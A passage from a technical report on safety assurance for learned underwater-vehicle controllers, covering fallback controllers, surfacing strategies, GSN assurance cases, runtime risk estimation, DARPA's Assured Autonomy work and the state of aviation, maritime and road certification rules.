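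The networks set speed and heading but did not adapt the low-level control law, so the trial is only indirect evidence for learned adaptive controllers. There is less evidence from underwater vehicles. *Vision-based Underwater Formation Control With Input Saturations via Barrier Lyapunov Functions* (2026) accounts for thruster limits, which the river filter's simple model did not, but its controller was not learned and was tested in simulation.

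### Whether PID is a sound fallback

PID is the obvious fallback for an AUV because engineers understand it and can verify its code, but it may perform badly when the decision module switches to it. The switch is likely to happen in strong currents or with changing loads, and operators may have chosen a learned controller because PID did badly in those conditions.

In the earlier payload example, a PID controller with an integral gain of 20 was stable until the vehicle picked up a 10 kg object. If that controller were the fallback, a learned controller might carry the object without trouble until an unrelated alarm caused a switch to the fallback, which would make the vehicle oscillate. A smaller integral gain would prevent this, and its slower response is acceptable in a fallback.

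Shared weaknesses also reduce the benefit of having two controllers. Suppose the learned controller fails on one mission in 100 and the fallback recovers the vehicle nine times out of ten. If the two fail independently, the operator loses the vehicle on one mission in 1,000. If half the learned controller's failures happen in currents that the fallback can't handle either, and the fallback still recovers the vehicle in nine out of ten of the other failures, the loss rate is about one in 180. A faulty velocity sensor or a jammed thruster could also affect both controllers in the same way.

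PID performed poorly in Chaffre and colleagues' tank trial, probably because of its tuning, but it can still be a sound fallback if its task is easier than following the survey line within 5 cm. It might only hold depth and drift with the current, or move slowly away from the seabed. Engineers should tune it for the worst load, current and thruster fault in which the module might switch, and then test the switch. They could copy the NF-15B team's method by simulating the mission repeatedly and forcing the switch half a second later in each run.

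### Surfacing and stopping

Many AUVs respond to a serious fault by surfacing or stopping, but surfacing can itself be a difficult control task. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) describes trials with failed actuators in a pool only 1.65 m deep. A conventional controller failed to bring the robot to the surface with one combination of failures, and the robot's attitude varied more under it than under a learned controller. The learned controller might recover more vehicles as a fallback, but it would itself need assurance.

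An underwater vehicle can release a weight and float to the surface without working thrusters. The release mechanism can fail too, and Autosub's new recovery-float system caused several faults in its first missions.

Stopping works for an aircraft on a taxiway because the brakes hold it still. An AUV that stops in a current of 0.3 m/s drifts 18 m a minute unless its thrusters hold it in place. A torpedo-shaped AUV also loses the use of its fins when it stops, and starts to rise if it is buoyant.

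A vehicle that surfaces under ice comes up against the underside of the ice, possibly where nobody can reach it. Returning to open water is usually safer. From 20 km under the ice, that takes 3.7 hours at 1.5 m/s, or 5.6 hours against a 0.5 m/s current. The fallback therefore has to navigate and avoid obstacles for hours, and the switching limit has to account for battery charge as well as distance. Cofer asks whether engineers can make the monitors and backup simpler to verify than the learned component. They probably can for an aircraft that only has to brake, but a fallback that brings an AUV home under ice is itself a substantial autonomous system.

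Surfacing near ships brings the vehicle to the depth of hulls and propellers, where crews are unlikely to see it. An AUV with a control fault but no leak could stay below the ships' draught, leave the traffic lane and then surface. If the AUV has a leak or a nearly empty battery, waiting might lose the vehicle, so surfacing at once could be less risky. The operator has to choose these responses before launch for each area and type of fault, and the decision module needs a rough estimate of the vehicle's position to select the right one.

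## Assurance cases and certification rules

An operator deciding whether to launch an AUV must judge the vehicle as a whole, but a proof, a sea trial or a fallback test provides only part of the evidence. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument. Certification rules determine whether anyone has to make such an argument and what evidence it must contain.

### An assurance case for a pipe-following BlueROV2

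Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The goal at the top is the main claim, strategies explain how smaller goals support it, and "solutions" at the bottom point to the evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications.

Suppose a BlueROV2 with a frozen steering policy has to inspect a pipeline. The top claim could be that the vehicle will hit something or be lost on no more than one mission in 1,000 on this pipeline, in currents of up to 0.5 metres per second. Nobody could check the claim if it didn't state these limits and the maximum failure rate.

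The engineers then look for hazards. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) works through this step for a simulated inspection AUV. It starts from properties that the mission should have, such as safe docking, then uses a hazard study and fault trees to find out how the vehicle could violate them. For the BlueROV2, the hazards would include hitting an obstacle, losing a thruster, losing track of the pipe and running out of battery. The argument about collisions could rest on three sub-claims:

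| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps a safe distance while its verified conditions hold | Reachability proofs, failure searches in simulation, tank and sea trials | The plant model matches the vehicle |
| The monitor notices in time when those conditions stop holding | Detection rates and delays in runs with deliberate faults | Faults at sea resemble the deliberate ones |
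| The fallback can recover the vehicle after any switch | Forced switches throughout a simulated mission, repeated in water | The fault that caused the switch doesn't disable the fallback |

Each sub-claim can look adequate while the top claim is false. Suppose the vehicle leaves its verified conditions on one mission in 50, the monitor misses 5% of these cases, and the fallback fails in 5% of the rest. If every such failure ends in a collision or a loss, the rate is

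0.02 · (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05) = 0.00195

or about one mission in 513, nearly twice the limit. Even the 5% figures take work to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of cases, the engineers would need 59 independent tests without a miss.

Published studies contain all three kinds of evidence, but an engineer couldn't simply combine them. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified one obstacle-avoiding policy, the study of confidence composition monitored a different one, and the thruster-fault trials used another simulated vehicle. In a real assurance case, all the evidence has to be about the same vehicle, software version and operating conditions. If the controller learns during operation, the first sub-claim also has to cover every set of weights the update rule permits.

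At a 2024 workshop, six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would expect from autonomous inspection robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that these bodies wanted explicit assumptions, coverage of both normal and fallback modes, tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and guarantees that a human operator could intervene. No operator can intervene when an AUV is out of contact, so its monitor and fallback have to do so instead. Sharing a sensor between the AI and the safety system would also make them less independent.

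### Updating the risk during a mission

A bowtie diagram shows how one hazard can develop into an accident. Threats are on the left, the "top event" (the loss of control over the hazard) is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers are placed between the threats and the top event, and recovery barriers between the top event and the consequences.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, drew a bowtie for a BlueROV2 following a pipeline in simulation. The threat is an obstacle that appears less than 30 m away, the top event is an obstacle less than 5 m away, and the consequence is a collision. For one threat, one prevention barrier and one recovery barrier, the collision rate is

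R(collision) = R(threat) · (1 − P1) · (1 − P2)

where P1 and P2 are the probabilities that the barriers work. If the vehicle meets an obstacle every two hours and the barriers work 90% and 80% of the time, it will have 0.01 collisions an hour. If a weak thruster lowers these figures to 70% and 50%, the rate rises to 0.075. The chance of at least one collision in t hours is 1 − e^(−R·t), so over a two-hour mission it rises from 2% to 14%.

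An ordinary bowtie diagram uses probabilities fixed at the design stage. ReSonAte makes them depend on the faults present, the surroundings and the outputs of runtime monitors, so the software can recalculate the risk during a mission. If the risk exceeds a limit, the matching goal in the assurance case is no longer valid and the vehicle can respond, for example by surfacing.

To estimate the barrier probabilities, Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations with one threat at a time. For yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a camera is blocked, they estimated the barrier's chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where the barrier failed k times in n encounters. Four failures in 50 encounters give 9.6%, and no failures in eight give 10%. The formula never gives zero, so a barrier that hasn't failed in a few encounters isn't treated as certain to work.

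The main test of ReSonAte used a simulated car, in 608 runs. The updated estimates fitted the collisions much better than a single fixed rate, even though the fixed rate was calculated from those same collisions. However, the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy when accidents are rare. ReSonAte's calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on raised the time for each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

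The underwater results are preliminary. Hartsell and colleagues used 350 simulated scenarios to estimate the probabilities, then showed one mission in which a thruster weakened after 45 seconds. The estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the work among the thrusters. They hadn't yet compared these estimates with actual collisions. The response also needs careful timing. A vehicle that surfaced as soon as the estimate passed a limit of 0.2 would have abandoned the mission just before the software reduced the risk, though with a limit of 0.1 it should have surfaced anyway because the risk remained too high.

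The published equations can also understate the risk when the vehicle's condition is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sonar is faulty, and the prevention and recovery barriers each fail 1% of the time with a working sonar and 50% of the time with a faulty one. The equations average each side of the bowtie separately, giving a 5.9% chance that each barrier fails and a 0.35% chance that both fail. But the same fault weakens both barriers, so the true chance that both fail is 2.5%, about seven times as high. The error disappears if a monitor identifies the fault with certainty, which is hardest with new or partial faults.

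### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

ReSonAte came out of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the programme's goal as "continual assurance" of systems with learned components. Developers would establish safety provisionally during design, then continue to monitor and update the evidence as the system and its surroundings changed.

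DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations after the first 18 months. Teams working with Boeing tested a small taxiing aircraft that routed around an obstacle on the runway and stopped when its camera image was noisy or obscured. HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked proofs on a military ground vehicle with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model. The vehicle's learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles.

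Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an AUV that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a prior map. According to DARPA's announcement, the learned system needed only basic guidance, used significantly less time and energy, and did in one mission what would typically take several. The announcement doesn't quantify these savings or report failure rates or the number of runs. It therefore shows that the teams could integrate learned components and assurance tools on working vehicles, but not how much safer the tools made them. DARPA wrote that important work remained before real-world deployment, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

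The programme's more lasting contribution to underwater assurance may be its shared test case. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how the pipe-following BlueROV2 project combined bowties and GSN with runtime monitoring, battery management and verification of the networks that interpret sonar images. Vanderbilt University's *ALC Toolchain* lets engineers trace claims in a GSN argument to the system models and evidence that support them. The university's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* provides the vehicle's software for simulation and describes it as also prepared for the real hardware. Other groups can therefore test a new monitor or controller on the same problem.

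### An assurance case that drove development

Teams often write the assurance case after they have built the system, when changes are expensive. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) set out a method in which engineers start the case with the first system design and refine it as they build. They applied it to a UK project for an AUV that would inspect and maintain structures, whose partners included the National Oceanography Centre and the software-verification company D-RisQ.

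The published part concerns the Last Response Engine, a safety controller between the operator and the autopilot. Wei and colleagues consider a vehicle working in an enclosed pond, where it could hit something or splash nearby workers. The controller has four modes: operator control, normal autonomy, high caution and collision avoidance. It allows the switch from operator control to normal autonomy only if the vehicle is moving at 0.1 m/s or less, is more than 7.5 m from any moving obstacle and more than 0.3 m from any fixed one, and is outside the exclusion zones.

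One claim in the assurance case is that the controller switches to high-caution mode and slows the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second when it detects a fixed obstacle nearby. Three smaller claims support it: the design contains the necessary transitions between modes, entering high-caution mode sets the lower speed, and the controller can't deadlock. Software checks the transitions in the design model, and a theorem prover checks for deadlock. If an engineer deletes a transition, the tool marks the affected part of the case as unsupported.

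The same tool checks hardware evidence. In a power supply for the proximity sensor, the safety-related parts have a combined 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 could cause a dangerous failure that no safety mechanism catches. The protected share is 1 − 8.5/129, or 93.4%, above the example's 90% target. If the processor's memory protection caught 90% of faults instead of 99%, the share would fall to 86.4% and the tool would flag the claim.

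Automatic checks can be wrong. Wei and colleagues write that one query examines transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the published code looks up t4, t6 and t7. Another check runs every 50 milliseconds and confirms that obstacle readings are within set ranges, such as 50 m either way horizontally. Before any sensor data arrive, the readings all default to zero, which would pass this check. A dead sensor could therefore appear to be working unless something else checked the age of the data.

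To measure the time saved, Wei and colleagues had three engineers each develop the same two subsystems. For the power supply, the engineer working by hand took 505 minutes, one using general modelling tools took 262, and one using the project's own tool took 87. Because only one engineer used each approach, differences in skill could explain part of the gap. The times also don't show whether the faster cases were any better. Planting faults in the designs and counting how many each engineer found would have tested that.

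The case study is most useful as an example of assuring the mechanism around a learned controller, because the Last Response Engine is a hand-written state machine and the paper describes no learned control. The team tested the runtime checks with simulated data because the AUV was not ready for operational trials. The published fragment marks several claims as needing support, including the claim that the software matches the verified model. Marking these gaps is good practice because it lets a reviewer see what remains to be done.

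### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method, along with poor guidance on building arguments and weak treatment of uncertainty. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A similar mistake would be easy to make with an AUV, for example by basing a safety case on the good simulated reward of the *CORL-AUV* policy that later failed its payload test.

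Hazard analysis helps counter the bias. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out that such analyses look for evidence that hazards exist, and it bases the safety argument on their results. But a team can still choose hazards that it already knows how to handle. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by requiring a documented search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and it proposes counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Outside reviewers are also a good defence, but they typically join late in the process.

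*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about general-purpose AI models, accepts that developers will engage in motivated reasoning. It proposes that they make the strongest case they can while other people try to defeat it. For the BlueROV2, the challengers could have the simulator and a set number of test dives to try to make the vehicle hit the pipe. This seems the most promising reply because it can produce new evidence as well as criticism of existing evidence.

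According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and not write safety cases at all. The paper replies that the real problem is "paper safety", where a document merely approves a decision already made. The disagreement depends on whether writing the argument changes what engineers do. A company could find out by counting the design changes, extra tests and cancelled missions that its assurance cases have caused. If there are none, Greenblatt is probably right about that company.

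Language models make it easier to write a plausible assurance case for a vehicle that hasn't been shown to be safe. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), two OpenAI models drafted a case for the BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle. When the models were given a template, an example and information about the vehicle, their drafts scored about 0.9 for similarity in meaning to a published case, where 1 means identical. Without that help, the drafts scored below 0.1. Similarity to an existing case doesn't show that the claims are true, and the paper recommends that experts check and correct such drafts.

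### Aircraft rules in December 2026

Under established aircraft software standards, developers must trace code to requirements, but this doesn't work for the weights of a trained network. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to address this problem. Their main standard is ARP6983, also numbered ED-324.

The standard is late, and as of 5 December 2026 developers have only a draft to work from. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave the committee's target for publication as June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December.

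ED-324 will remain voluntary after publication unless an aviation authority accepts it as a way to comply with its rules. In practice, manufacturers tend to follow such standards once they are accepted. ED-324 covers the development process, including how developers specify, train and verify a model. The committee planned the first version around supervised learning completed before use. That would exclude learning in operation and reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the learned AUV controllers.

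The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance" to mean evidence that developers have properly managed a model's data, training and verification. Its 2024 guidance was not binding and covered only models frozen at the time of approval. In late 2025 the agency began consulting on formal provisions. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project to find concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance requirements, which suggests that it defined them before engineers had settled on how to meet them.

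The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, allows a complex function that conventional methods can't fully assure, provided that trusted monitors and recovery functions keep the aircraft within safe limits. The evidence therefore mainly concerns the monitors, the recovery functions and the switch to them. In principle, this could allow a controller to keep learning in operation, but a regulator would still have to accept the argument for the particular aircraft.

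### Ships, road vehicles and small AUVs

The rules for ships and cars are less specific about adaptive control. The details here were published by 2025, and some may have changed since. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous surface ships in 2026 and a mandatory one taking effect in 2032. The code sets goals for functions such as navigation and calls for risk assessments and defined operating limits. It is meant for large cargo ships and has no specific test for a controller that changes its weights at sea.

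The certification rules closest to AUVs come from classification societies, which are private organisations that inspect and certify ships. Their rules bind an owner by contract, or when an insurer or government requires certification. Germanischer Lloyd, now part of DNV, published rules for unmanned submersibles in 2009 that name AUVs, and Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. Such rules can require evidence about the hull, power supply, control system and recovery arrangements, but they predate most learned underwater controllers and give little help in judging one.

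For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are both voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for an argument that covers an AI component's safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. It suits a model that developers retrain and reassess between releases much better than one that updates itself while driving. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle but doesn't prescribe a particular technology or test score. It allows learning after deployment if the developer can show that the changes don't compromise safety, which is difficult to do.

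None of the machine-learning standards covers small AUVs specifically. The builder of a BlueROV2-sized vehicle will usually have to meet general workplace-safety law, site permit conditions, and the client's and insurer's requirements. The builder could adopt UL 4600's whole-vehicle safety case and ASTM F3269's approach to monitors and fallbacks, but this would not certify the vehicle under either standard. For now, the client or insurer who reads the assurance case may be the only outside party to examine the learned controller before launch.
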